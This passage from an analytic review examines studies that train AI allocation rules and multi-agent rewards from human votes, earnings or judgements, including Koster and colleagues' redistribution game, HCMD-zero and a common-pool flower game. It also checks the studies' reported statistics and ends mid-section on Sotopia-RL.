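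Koster and colleagues then held a round-robin tournament in which virtual players voted on pairs of rules from this family. The liberal egalitarian rule beat every opponent. It won about 65% of the votes against rules that ignored a player's own contribution and 53.3% against the libertarian rule, but only 50.6% against an even mixture of the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. The researchers used the liberal egalitarian rule as the network's opponent throughout training. A later method from the same group, HCMD-zero, does not use a hand-picked opponent.

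### Training the rule

Each round, the network that divides the fund receives 12 numbers, which are the endowment, contribution and fraction contributed for each of the four players. It returns four positive shares that add up to 1, so it can move coins between players but can't create or destroy any.

The allocation rule is a graph network, which treats each player as a point with links to the others. For every ordered pair of players, it computes a message from both players' numbers. It adds up the messages arriving at each player and uses the total to update what it has stored about that player. After two such passes, it turns the results into shares. It applies the same functions to every player, so it can't learn to favour a particular seat, and if two players swapped places, their shares would swap too.

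The researchers also gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, so the same contributions from players with the same endowments always lead to the same split. The network therefore can't reward a player's past generosity, but its rule is easy to display. Koster and colleagues plotted the head player's share of the fund against the fraction that the head player contributed and the average fraction that the tail players contributed.

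Training took 10,000 updates. For each update, the researchers simulated 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule. They paired the games and used the voting model to obtain 2,048 votes, one from each of the four virtual players in every pair. They then adjusted the network to raise its expected number of votes.

A change in the rule affects votes in two ways. It changes what players receive for given contributions, and it changes what they contribute in later rounds. The first effect is easy to calculate, because the payouts vary smoothly with the network's settings. The second is harder, since virtual players contribute whole coins chosen at random according to their probabilities, and there is no smooth path from the settings to a whole number of coins. The researchers handled both effects by taking the gradient of

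$$S=J+\bar J\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{t=2}^{10}\log p(c_{i,t}).$$

Here $J$ is the expected number of votes from a game, and $\bar J$ is the same number treated as a constant. The term $p(c_{i,t})$ is the probability that player $i$ makes the contribution recorded in round $t$. This probability depends on the allocation rule because the virtual player's inputs include earlier payouts.

The first term covers the direct effect of payouts on votes. The second makes contributions more likely if they occurred in games that won many votes, which is the basic idea of policy-gradient methods. To reduce noise, the researchers measured votes relative to the batch average, so contributions in games with fewer votes than average became less likely. The sum starts at round 2 because players choose their first contribution before the rule has paid them anything.

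### The vote lottery

In the elections with real people, each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, as if one ballot were drawn at random and followed. If three players chose A and one chose B, the group had a 75% chance of playing under A.

Suppose a player expects to earn $u_A$ from four more rounds under A and $u_B$ under B. Changing this player's vote from B to A raises the chance of A by 25 percentage points, so it changes the player's expected earnings by $(u_A-u_B)/4$, however the others vote. A player who expects to earn more under A, or prefers A for any other reason, therefore always does better by voting for A.

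This makes the lottery strategy-proof, a property that Gibbard (1977) studied in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Majority voting between two options is also strategy-proof, but it can leave a player with no reason to vote carefully. If the group used majority voting, with a coin toss to settle ties, a player whose three partners had all chosen A couldn't change the result and would lose nothing by voting at random. Under the lottery, that player's vote for B would still give B a 25% chance.

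The drawback of the lottery is that a group voting three to one plays under the less popular rule a quarter of the time. For groups that really have to choose between two options, *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) shows that majority voting is in many settings the best truthful method that treats all voters alike, measured by the benefit voters can expect before they know which option they will prefer. The lottery is more useful for an experiment designed to measure preferences, because every vote affects each rule's chance of being chosen.

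### How the learned rule did

The table shows the learned rule's share of the votes, calculated from the counts Koster and colleagues list for each set of endowments. The last column is for a rule trained on a different kind of simulated player.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against rule trained on rational players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
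| [10, 2, 2, 2] | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| [10, 4, 4, 4] | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| [10, 6, 6, 6] | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| [10, 8, 8, 8] | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| [10, 10, 10, 10] | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |
| All | 66.1% | 60.8% | 53.8% | 57.2% |

Two of the totals differ slightly from the printed ones. The published article gives 66.2% for the learned rule's 513 votes out of 776 against the strict egalitarian rule, a rounding difference. Both the preprint and the article give 951 votes out of 1,744, or 54.5%, against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the counts for the five sets of endowments add up to 951 out of 1,768, or 53.8%. The total of 1,768 also fits the 4,776 participants reported for the first three experiments. The figure of 2,508 participants for these elections seems to leave out the 776 people who compared the learned rule with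 the strict egalitarian one. Koster and colleagues have released their data, so others can repeat the count.

None of this changes the overall result that the learned rule beat all three hand-written rules. The statistical tests also accounted for the tendency of the four players in a group to vote alike.

Most of the learned rule's margin over the liberal egalitarian rule, which was the strongest opponent and the one used in training, comes from groups with equal endowments. In groups with unequal endowments, the learned rule won 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%), close to a tie. In the equal groups, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are the same, so the elections against them compared the same two rules. The learned rule won 319 of the 504 votes in those two elections (63.3%). Its clearest success was therefore against a rule that returns each player's contribution with the growth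 added.

At [10, 2, 2, 2], the learned rule received 43.5% of the votes. Koster and colleagues pool these groups with those at [10, 4, 4, 4], which raises the share to 47.4%, and report no reliable difference between the rules. Their test was one-sided, so it could detect a win for the learned rule but not a loss. If the 372 votes at [10, 2, 2, 2] had been independent, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. Agreement within groups raises that probability somewhat, but the result still looks more like a narrow loss for the learned rule than a tie.

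### What the network learned to do

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule pays people according to the fraction of their endowment that they contribute. This moves coins from the head player to the tail players. The main difference is that the learned rule, according to Koster and colleagues, returned almost nothing to players unless they contributed about half of their endowment.

Suppose the tail players at [10, 4, 4, 4] contribute everything and the head player contributes 3 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule would pay the head player 2.2 coins, for a final total of 9.2. A rule that paid the head player nothing would leave them with 7 and give the 2.2 coins to the tail players. The rule can't take coins that a player keeps, so a head player who contributes nothing still ends with 10. The penalty increases the loss from a small contribution, which leaves players to choose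 between contributing a lot and withdrawing.

Tacchetti and colleagues report that, when endowments were equal, the rule overcompensated people who contributed generously. They suggest that this helped players discover sooner that contributing pays. It would also explain how the rule could beat the libertarian one, under which contributing everything is already each player's best strategy. Players have only ten rounds to learn how a rule works, so those who learn sooner have more rounds to benefit.

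Among the rules tested, the learned one also achieved a favourable balance between the group's total earnings and equality, although the network was trained only to maximise votes.

### Why the rational players misled the network

Collecting thousands of human games would be unnecessary if simple self-interested players could take their place. To test this, Koster and colleagues trained another network in the same way but replaced the imitation-trained players with "rational players". Each of these has a generosity $g$ and contributes

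$$c=\frac{e}{1+e^{-g}}$$

coins from an endowment of $e$ (the other $e$ in the formula is the usual base of exponentials). With $g=0$ it contributes half its endowment. After every round, it changes $g$ in the direction that would have increased its own earnings if the others had contributed the same amounts. The players differ in their initial generosity and in how quickly they learn. To keep the comparison fair, they voted by the same formula as the imitation-trained players, so the two sets of simulated players differed only in how they contributed.

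When endowments were unequal, the rule trained on these players paid most of the fund to the tail players and neglected the head player. When people played under it, head players soon stopped contributing, and everyone earned less, including the tail players. Tail players have three of the four votes in each group, but favoring them did not win a majority. The rule trained on human data won 421 of 736 votes, or 57.2%.

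One possible reason is that a rational player considers only how much it would get back for contributing one more coin. A rational head player that gets back 1.1 coins for each extra coin it contributes keeps raising its contribution, even when the tail players receive most of the fund. A person in that position might not notice such a small gain, or might resent the arrangement and give up on it.

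The two rules were almost equally popular with equal endowments and at [10, 4, 4, 4], where the rule based on human data got 51.4% of the vote. That rule won most clearly when inequality was milder, at [10, 6, 6, 6] and [10, 8, 8, 8]. The experiment shows that imitation helped compared with this particular model of a rational player, but a more realistic model might close the gap.

### Human referees

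In a fourth experiment, Koster and colleagues tested whether people could do as well as the network if they had the same goal. They recruited 61 former players as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In training, which took up to an hour, the referees studied the game, answered quiz questions and divided the fund in three ten-round practice games with virtual players, learning after each game how many votes they had won. Each then refereed a group of new players at [10, 4, 4, 4], who also played under the learned rule.

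The new players gave the learned rule 62.4% of their votes according to the published article, or 63.3% according to the preprint. The network's speed doesn't explain this preference, because the researchers added delays that brought its average decision time to 40 seconds, compared with 33 for the human referees. The players also didn't know which referee was human. Koster and colleagues note that people who knew might have preferred a human referee for that reason alone.

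The human referees were less willing than the network to give a head player a low payout, and they rewarded tail players too little for contributing generously from a small endowment. Unlike the network, the referees could take a player's earlier conduct into account, but they still won fewer votes.

The network's better performance isn't surprising, since it had trained on about 5 million simulated games under its own rule, while the referees had three full practice games and a short refresher. Koster and colleagues still consider the referees a strong baseline because people have a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. But a simple formula seems to have been a stronger baseline. At the same endowments, the liberal egalitarian rule won 48.2% of the votes against the learned rule, while the human referees won fewer than 38%. These results come from different groups of players,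 but they suggest that the referees would have done better by calculating each player's fraction and paying in proportion.

### Were people voting for themselves?

After the vote, participants answered seven questions about which of the two referees would be better for everyone, for them individually and for the majority, and which was fairer, more lenient, more transparent and better at encouraging collaboration. The answer about doing better individually was by far the strongest predictor of votes, with a t statistic of about 26. (A t statistic measures how large an effect is compared with its uncertainty, and values above 2 usually count as significant.) All the other answers except the one about leniency also predicted votes, with t statistics above 4. Koster and colleagues concluded that voting was mostly but not exclusively self-interested. Since the questions came after the vote, some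 participants may have chosen answers that justified how they had voted.

The payout data support the same conclusion without relying on anyone's explanations. The researchers tried to predict votes from three differences between the rules: the player's payout relative to endowment, the player's payout in coins, and the group's total contributions. Relative payout was a significant predictor in all four comparisons. The payout in coins was significant against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, where its t statistics were larger than those for relative payout. This suggests that the voting model, which uses only relative payout, leaves out part of what mattered to players. The group's total contributions did not help predict votes once the player's own payouts were known.

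The players were therefore close to answering the question "Under which rule did I earn more?" Artificial agents trained on that question about rounds of the public goods game learn to keep their coins, as the earlier example showed. The question causes less trouble here because the answers train the rule and not the players. Each player's payout depends on what the others contribute, so a rule can win selfish votes by getting everyone to contribute more. Players who vote selfishly can still favour a rule that takes from one player to pay three others, which is the basis of the main objection to the method.

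### The objection from majority tyranny

A rule that maximises votes may benefit a majority at a minority's expense. Koster and colleagues raise this objection and give several replies. In their game, as in most societies, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, so the minority at risk is the richer player. They think this makes the problem less acute, but admit that using the method more generally could favour a majority over a minority that needs protection. They suggest adding constraints to the network's objective, as laws protect minorities from elected governments. The people running such a project would also choose the competing rules, study the winner and decide whether to use it.

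The failure of the rule trained on rational players is also somewhat reassuring, because neglecting the head player was unpopular even though tail players had three quarters of the votes. But the head player was protected by being able to stop contributing, which mattered because that player held 10 of the group's 22 coins at [10, 4, 4, 4] and 10 of its 16 at [10, 2, 2, 2]. In a group with endowments of [10, 10, 10, 2], the poorest player would have only 2 of 32 coins, and the others would lose little if that player stopped contributing. Some of the pilot games did include one much poorer player, with endowments of [10, 9, 8, 3], but Koster and colleagues report no votes from those games, so their published results don't show how the method would treat a poor minority.

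A constraint would help such a player only if someone decided what minimum treatment to guarantee. If the designers decided, they would again be writing their own idea of fairness into part of the objective, which voting was supposed to avoid. Players could vote on the constraint, but a majority might reject it.

*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022) objects to calling the method democratic. It describes the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argues that democracy also requires political leadership, organisations that represent different groups, and public deliberation. Deliberation matters especially for preference learning because people may change their minds when they hear one another's reasons. A system that adds up votes treats their preferences as fixed. In the investment game, a head player cannot explain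 why a payout seems unfair and can only contribute less.

This criticism limits what the vote counts can justify, but it doesn't cast doubt on the counts themselves. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, accept that training on votes is only a limited form of democracy. They hope that language models might help people reach agreement through discussion as well as voting. They also warn that participants may try to influence a future rule if they know their behaviour will be used to train it.

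## Training without a fixed rival, and training for group earnings

In the 2022 voting study, the network trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament of hand-written rules. A designer facing a new problem may have no strong rule to train against. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) had the network compete against a copy of itself instead. Several of the same researchers later dropped the elections and trained a network to increase players' total earnings.

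### Elections between copies

HCMD-zero uses the same investment game. Groups play two ten-round games and then vote, but here the majority decides which rule applies in a third game. Training repeats four steps:

1. New groups of four play two games, both under the current version of the rule, and each player votes for the game they preferred.
2. The researchers refit two models to all the data they have collected so far. One imitates how people contribute, and the other predicts how they vote.
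3. Using these models in place of people, they run simulated elections between two copies of the rule and adjust the rule to win more votes.
4. They run simulated elections among all the versions saved so far. If the newest version no longer has a clear advantage over the earlier ones, training stops. Otherwise, new groups play under it and the cycle starts again.

In an election between two identical copies, each receives half the votes on average. A small change to one copy can raise its expected share above half, and training searches for such changes. The improved version then replaces both copies, so the next election again starts with an even expected split.

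The final step compares the newest version with every earlier one, not just the one before it. This helps because majority preferences can go in circles. Suppose three rules divide 9 coins among three players as (5, 4, 0), (0, 5, 4) and (4, 0, 5). The second rule beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A network trained only to beat its predecessor could cycle through these rules forever. In the simulated elections for HCMD-zero, later versions kept beating earlier ones, by shrinking margins, until the seventh round.

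### What a vote between identical rules can show

Two games under the same rule can turn out very differently because people may behave differently each time. Suppose the rule is an equal split and the endowments are [10, 4, 4, 4]. If everyone contributes everything in the first game but the head player contributes nothing in the second, the head player earns more in the second game and the tail players earn less. The tail players will probably vote for the first game and the head player for the second. We can learn from these votes which results people like, but not which rule is better, since both games used the same one.

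The voting model uses this by scoring games instead of rules. A game's score is a weighted sum of 120 numbers, which are the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each of the ten rounds. The difference between two games' scores gives the probability of a vote for each, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Once its weights are fitted, the model can also predict votes between games played under different rules.

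This model is less restrictive than the one in the voting study, which included only a player's own payout relative to endowment. It can account for the coins that players keep, since these are the endowment minus the contribution, and it can weight other players' earnings. But a weighted sum can't represent a dislike of inequality itself, because an extra coin for another player changes the score by the same amount whether that player is already ahead or far behind.

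The method also only lets people compare results that the current rule produces. If the rule never pays a player who contributes nothing, people's votes can't show how they would react to such a payment. The votes in the training sessions also had no consequences, because the same rule would apply in the third game whatever the players chose. Players had reason to vote carefully only because they didn't know this. According to Balaguer and colleagues, participants didn't know how the rule worked and thought it changed between games, although it didn't change in these sessions.

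### A narrow result

The researchers collected data in seven rounds, with 42 to 101 groups in each. In total, 1,656 people took part in 414 groups, and the study cost about $40,000. The groups played 1,242 ten-round games, about a quarter as many as the earlier study's 4,809.

Balaguer and colleagues then recruited new players to compare the final rule with the liberal egalitarian rule. The learned rule won 54.3% of the votes. After correcting for the tendency of players in a group to vote alike, the p-value was below 0.06. This means that if people had no preference between the rules, a result this strong would occur by chance up to 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The paper doesn't state how many people voted in this test.

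This result does not establish the abstract's claim that the rule was "preferred by human participants over a strong baseline". The rule from the voting study won a similar share against the same opponent, but with more than 1,700 votes and a p-value below 0.001. HCMD-zero's rule therefore plausibly has a small real advantage, but its own test is too weak to confirm it. The abstract also says that the rule became steadily more likely to be preferred during training. The evidence for this comes from simulated votes, because the training groups never compared one version with another.

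The rule trained without a hand-picked opponent, like the one from the voting study, pays almost nothing to players who contribute only a small fraction of their endowment. This similarity suggests that the choice of opponent mattered little in this game. The rule became stricter about low contributions during training. When the tail players had 8 coins each and contributed 2, a head player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund under the fourth version and 6.1% under the seventh.

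### Players who change with the rule

Virtual players can become outdated when a new rule changes how people behave, as in the voting study. *The AI Economist*, a study of tax policy with simulated workers, describes the same difficulty. Each tax change alters what the workers gain from their actions, which makes training unstable.

Balaguer and colleagues measured this shift by testing models from earlier rounds on data from later ones. On the fourth round's data, the second round's contribution model had a loss 23.3% higher than the fourth round's model, and the third round's model had a loss 13.8% higher. They conclude that people's behaviour had changed as the rule changed.

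Some of that gap would probably have appeared even if behaviour had stayed the same. The fourth model, trained on data from the fourth round, was also a larger network than the earlier two. The third model had data from 169 groups, compared with 118 for the second. A cleaner test would fit models of equal size to equal amounts of data from different rounds.

The researchers limited training to 2,000 updates in each round before the last because such a shift was possible. More updates would take the rule further from the games that the virtual players had learned from, while fewer would require more rounds with paid participants. They allowed 10,000 updates in the final round, after which the only check was the vote between the trained rule and the liberal egalitarian rule.

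This approach also requires people to play under unfinished rules, which is harmless when a bad rule costs them a few coins. For real policies, Balaguer and colleagues suggest restricting the possible rules beforehand, for instance by starting with a rule already trained on simulated data.

### A common pool that can run out

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a network to increase players' total earnings without using votes. Their game begins with a pool of 200 flowers. Each round, a rule divides some or all of the pool among four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. The returned flowers grow by 40%, but the pool can never hold more than 200. If the players receive $e_i$ flowers and return $c_i$, the pool changes as follows:

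$$R_{t+1}=\min\Big(200,\;R_t-\sum_i e_i+1.4\sum_i c_i\Big).$$

The pool can shrink quickly. In an example screen from the study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), four players received 50 flowers each and returned 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned flowers grew to 58.8, the entire pool for the next round.

The pool stays full if everyone keeps about 29% of what they receive, or 14.3 of 50 flowers. If one player keeps an extra flower, the pool shrinks by 1.4 flowers. Under an equal split, if everyone went on keeping 29%, each player would keep 0.1 fewer flowers in every later round. After three rounds, the group would have lost more than that player gained, but the player would take ten rounds to lose as much as they gained. Anyone who thinks the game might end sooner therefore has a reason to keep too much.

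The hand-written rules in the study mix an equal split with one proportional to what players returned in the previous round:

$$e_{i,t}=w\,\frac{R_t}{4}+(1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}.$$

The equal rule has $w=1$, the proportional rule $w=0$ and the mixed rule $w=0.5$. Under the equal rule, players can return nothing and still receive a share of what others return. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing even once receives nothing from then on, and so has nothing to return.

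The researchers first recorded 537 games under random allocations, mixtures of the two rules and early versions of the network. They used these games to train virtual players, and then trained the network to maximise the flowers the virtual players kept over 40 rounds. This network had a memory of earlier rounds, unlike the one in the voting study, though a version without memory did almost as well.

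### What people earned under each rule

The whole project involved 4,952 participants from the UK and the US. In the first experiment, 640 new players played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each of the three hand-written rules and 40 under the learned one. The table includes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all four players earn the same and 0.75 when one earns everything.

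| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four players active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

The article describes the 55% as a share of the 26 games that lasted, but no whole number of games out of 26 comes to 55%. Since 55% of all 40 games is exactly 22, the table treats the figure as a share of all games. If it is instead a share of the 26, about 14 games ended with everyone active, barely more than the 12 under the mixed rule.

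Players earned about 150% more in total under the learned rule than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the other three. Earnings were also more equal under the learned rule than under the proportional rule. They were even more equal under the equal and mixed rules, but mainly because the pool usually ran out and everyone earned little.

The learned rule divided the pool more evenly when the pool was large, and was harsher on players who returned little when the pool was small. It usually excluded them for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. This avoided the proportional rule's permanent exclusions but still gave players a reason to return flowers.

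Koster and colleagues also found that the network's offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they had returned in earlier rounds. They take this as a sign that generous offers coaxed people into returning more. However, some of this relationship is automatic, because players can't return more than they receive.

### A simpler rule that players liked better

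The network's behaviour suggested a rule that people could understand. Koster and colleagues kept the formula for mixing equal and proportional shares but let $w$ depend on the size of the pool:

$$w=\Big(\frac{R}{200}\Big)^{k}.$$

They tried many values of $k$ with the virtual players and found the highest earnings at $k=22$. With such a high exponent, the rule is almost entirely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what the rule offers a player who returned nothing in the previous round.

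| Flowers in the pool | Weight on the equal split | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players could return only whole flowers, so anyone offered less than one had to keep it and remained excluded. Waiting until the pool is nearly full gives returning players enough to take part again.

A second experiment compared this interpolating rule with the learned and proportional rules, again with 40 groups per rule. Earnings were higher under the interpolating and learned rules than under the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the first two. The interpolating rule led to less inequality than either of the others. Simulations with the virtual players had predicted this outcome well, although none of the players' training data came from the interpolating rule. The virtual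 players may have generalized better than HCMD-zero's early models because they were trained on games under many different rules, while each round of HCMD-zero added data from only one.

The researchers then used 990 games to train new virtual players and a new network. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, people earned more under the new network than under the interpolating rule, but their earnings were less equal. Players still preferred the interpolating rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

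These ratings are weaker evidence than a vote, because each group rated only the rule it had played under. The instructions also differed. Players under the interpolating rule learned how it responded to the size of the pool, while players under the network learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the difference in popularity may come from the explanation, though a simple rule does have the advantage of being easy to explain.

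A fourth experiment tested whether the network's advantage would last once players had more experience. Eighty new groups played three games in a row, half under the new network and half under the proportional rule. This time, the instructions for the proportional rule explained that the pool would last if everyone kept 29%. Earnings were higher under the network in all three games. Between the first game and the third, they rose under the network but fell under the proportional rule, despite the added experience and better instructions.

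### A version on networks, without people

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the idea from one pool to many overlapping ones. It simulates 50 players on a network, with no human participants. Each player is at the centre of a pool shared with its neighbours. Players either contribute or defect, and tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Those who run too low on resources can't contribute.

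With equal sharing, cooperation fell almost to zero. Proportional sharing kept about half the players cooperating, but the Gini coefficient rose to about 0.65. Oin and colleagues trained a neural network to raise average resources. It brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3, on player networks with a few highly connected players.

Seven of eight training runs succeeded when the network began by imitating the equal, proportional and interpolating rules, but none of the eight succeeded without the interpolating rule. The study therefore supports building on that rule, but the training didn't rediscover the same principle independently.

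As in the study with people, the researchers replaced the neural network with a simpler rule based on its behaviour. The rule combines equal shares, proportional shares and a share reserved for the player at the centre of the pool, with weights that depend on local resources and the number of neighbours. In simulations of 20,000 steps on new networks of players, the rule kept cooperation high, while the original neural network became less stable. The simulated players follow a fixed formula for copying their neighbours, so we don't know how people would respond to the rule.

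### When to train on votes and when on earnings

Players can vote for a rule change that lowers the group's total earnings. Suppose a change costs the head player 10 coins and brings each of the three tail players 2. If everyone voted for the rule that earned them more, the change would pass three votes to one, even though the group would lose 4 coins.

Total earnings are a better training signal than votes when the benefits of a rule take time to appear. In the flower game, players who keep everything share 200 flowers in the first round and get nothing afterwards. Players who keep only the sustainable share receive about 57 a round between them, or 171 after three rounds and nearly 2,300 after 40. A vote after three rounds could therefore favour a rule that encouraged people to empty the pool. Voting at the end would avoid this only if voters had played long enough to see the consequences.

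Training on earnings also removes the error that comes from predicting how people will vote, because the simulation counts every coin or flower exactly. The designer still needs virtual players that behave like people.

The disadvantage is that the total doesn't depend on how earnings are divided. If one player received the whole pool each round and returned enough to refill it, that player would earn 57 flowers a round, the same total as four players sharing the pool equally. Koster and colleagues' network produced more equal earnings, but it wasn't trained to reduce inequality, so its objective didn't guarantee that result.

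A designer who adds equality to the goal has to decide how much it matters. Tacchetti and colleagues describe how the AI Economist's network maximised the product of total income and a measure of equality. Doubling income while halving equality would therefore leave the score unchanged. Nobody asked the people who might live under such a policy whether they would accept that exchange. A vote leaves the judgement to the players, which is useful when the designer doesn't know how they weigh income against equality.

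The experiments don't show which objective people would prefer in practice, because the voting studies and the flower study used different games. Researchers could compare the objectives directly by training one network on votes and another on earnings in the same game, describing both rules equally well, and letting people play under both before choosing.

A designer can also combine the two approaches by asking people about their own costs and benefits, then choosing how to add them up. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a planner who asks participants which of two allocations they prefer, estimates each person's costs from the answers, and looks for the allocation with the lowest total cost. To discourage misreporting, the planner uses Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which follow the same principle as the charges Park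 and colleagues proposed for judges. The designer still decides that everyone's costs count equally.

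## Training the players in a dilemma from judgements of their conduct

Thousands of people have voted on rules for dividing a common fund, but researchers have far less evidence from people judging how artificial players behave in a social dilemma. Most methods for training these players replace the human judge with a formula, a language model, the other agents or an estimate based on past behaviour.

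Whoever the judge is, the trained player may later meet partners who don't cooperate. Piche and colleagues trained agents on summed rewards that did well among themselves, but selfish agents exploited them. A judge who watches only groups of cooperators can't tell an agent that would resist a defector from one that would keep cooperating with it.

### How much human evidence there is

Much of the research uses two games about picking apples. In Clean Up, apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and cleaning the river earns no reward. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers.

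In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied people playing Clean Up in groups of five. Groups succeeded when players could identify each other and track each other's contributions, but failed when players were anonymous. The successful groups took turns cleaning.

The researchers then trained artificial agents with a hand-written reward for reputation. It mainly penalised an agent for contributing less than its peers, with a smaller penalty for contributing much more. Like the human players, these agents took turns, and they failed when anonymous. The researchers compared the agents' behaviour with the human players', but the humans didn't label anything, so their opinions had no part in the training. Still, the experiment suggests that a judge of Clean Up would need to be able to tell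 the players apart, because a recording that hides their identities may show a clean river and plenty of apples without revealing that the same two players did all the cleaning.

The direct human evidence here comes from one ten-person pilot study of a bargaining game. None of the studies described below trained agents on human labels in Clean Up, Harvest, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent games, though such experiments may exist.

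### One label for the whole group

The closest match to Christiano and colleagues' procedure in one of the apple games uses simulated labels. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, had a program compare pairs of Harvest episodes on a chosen measure and prefer the episode with the higher score. The measures included:

- efficiency, the total reward that the agents collect
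- equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards
- peace, the share of time in which agents are not out of play because a rival has tagged them.

All the agents share one reward model, whose input is only a single agent's surroundings and action. Caftory and colleagues trained it in two ways. The first joins all the agents' records from an episode and fits the model to the label for the combined record. The second takes one agent's record from each episode and gives it the group's label.

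The second version labels some conduct wrongly, because a free rider in a successful group gets a better label than a contributor in an unsuccessful one. These errors can average out. Suppose that each player in the four-player public goods game contributes either everything or nothing, with equal probability. If we compare a contributor from one round with a free rider from another and discard ties, the contributor comes from the better round 86% of the time. The signal would be weaker if free riders tended to appear in the most productive groups.

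Caftory and colleagues report that their method can bring behaviour closer to the chosen measures than standard rewards do, and that agents learned to hold back when apples were scarce. They regard this as a proof of concept, since they tested only one game. The researchers chose the measures themselves, so the judgement of the agents' conduct is their own.

An agent that has learned to leave apples for later may lose them to a selfish newcomer. Tagging is the game's only direct way to stop the newcomer, and training agents to be peaceful discourages it. A designer who wants agents to defend the apples would therefore need labels that treat tagging a defector differently from tagging a cooperator.

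### A language model as the judge

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to do most of the judging. Before training, a user describes the desired behaviour with a few labelled examples or a short phrase. During training, a program turns the outcome of each episode into text and asks GPT-3 whether the agent behaved as the user wanted. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, so there is no separate reward model to fit.

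The experiments used three kinds of game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. The trained agent was the second player, with an objective such as rejecting any offer below 30%. The matrix games were one-step games for two players, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with objectives such as the highest total reward or equal rewards. In the negotiation game, DealOrNoDeal, the agent had to agree with a fixed partner on how to divide books, hats and balls, while negotiating in a style such as "stubborn" or "competitive".

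The table gives averages across the objectives. The comparison judge in the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation game was a smaller model trained on the same examples. In the matrix games it was GPT-3 without a description of the objective.

| Game | GPT-3's labels correct | Comparison judge's labels correct | Agents correct after training with GPT-3 | Agents correct after training with comparison judge |
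|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% |

Agents in the matrix games did better than their judge, GPT-3, because several outcomes could satisfy an objective and an agent needed to find only one. GPT-3 was less accurate for most objectives when the researchers shuffled which actions led to which payoffs. They suspect that its training data included the usual versions of these games.

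In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 could judge well from a single example if the user explained the label. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average. In the negotiation game, the smaller model needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3's accuracy.

All these figures measure agreement with rules that the researchers wrote, such as the 30% threshold. The pilot study used the wishes of ten real users, who each chose a negotiating style and picked three example negotiations from a list of ten. For each example, they said whether the agent had shown that style and briefly explained why. Kwon and colleagues trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with every yes and no reversed. The users then rated how well each agent matched their style in ten new negotiations. The first agent averaged 3.72 out of 5 and the second 1.56.

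The difference is large enough to show that the users' answers affected the training. However, the reversed agent was easy to beat, since it had learned to do the opposite of what the user wanted. A harder test would compare the first agent with one trained only on the name of the style. The pilot also used only thirty labelled negotiations, and GPT-3 had to generalise from them to everything else the agents did.

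Four users chose styles such as polite or compromising for their agents, four chose styles such as stubborn or ambitious, and two chose "versatile". The agent's partner had no say in the style, although it affected the partner's results too. In the researchers' own tests of the styles, agents trained as "push-overs" earned 2.95 points less than their partner on average, while competitive agents earned 2.92 more. The competitive agents reached agreement in 88% of negotiations, compared with 100% for the push-overs.

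Whether a defector can exploit such an agent therefore depends on what the user asks for. A push-over is easy to exploit by design. A player who rejects offers below 30% in the Ultimatum Game limits a greedy proposer to 70% of the money. In the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that has learned to cooperate cannot respond to a defection, because it has no later move.

### Rewards for single utterances

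A single yes-or-no judgement of a long conversation doesn't show which remarks helped. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to divide the credit among the remarks. The conversations took place in Sotopia, an environment in which two agents talk while each pursues a private goal, such as persuading the other or getting a good price.

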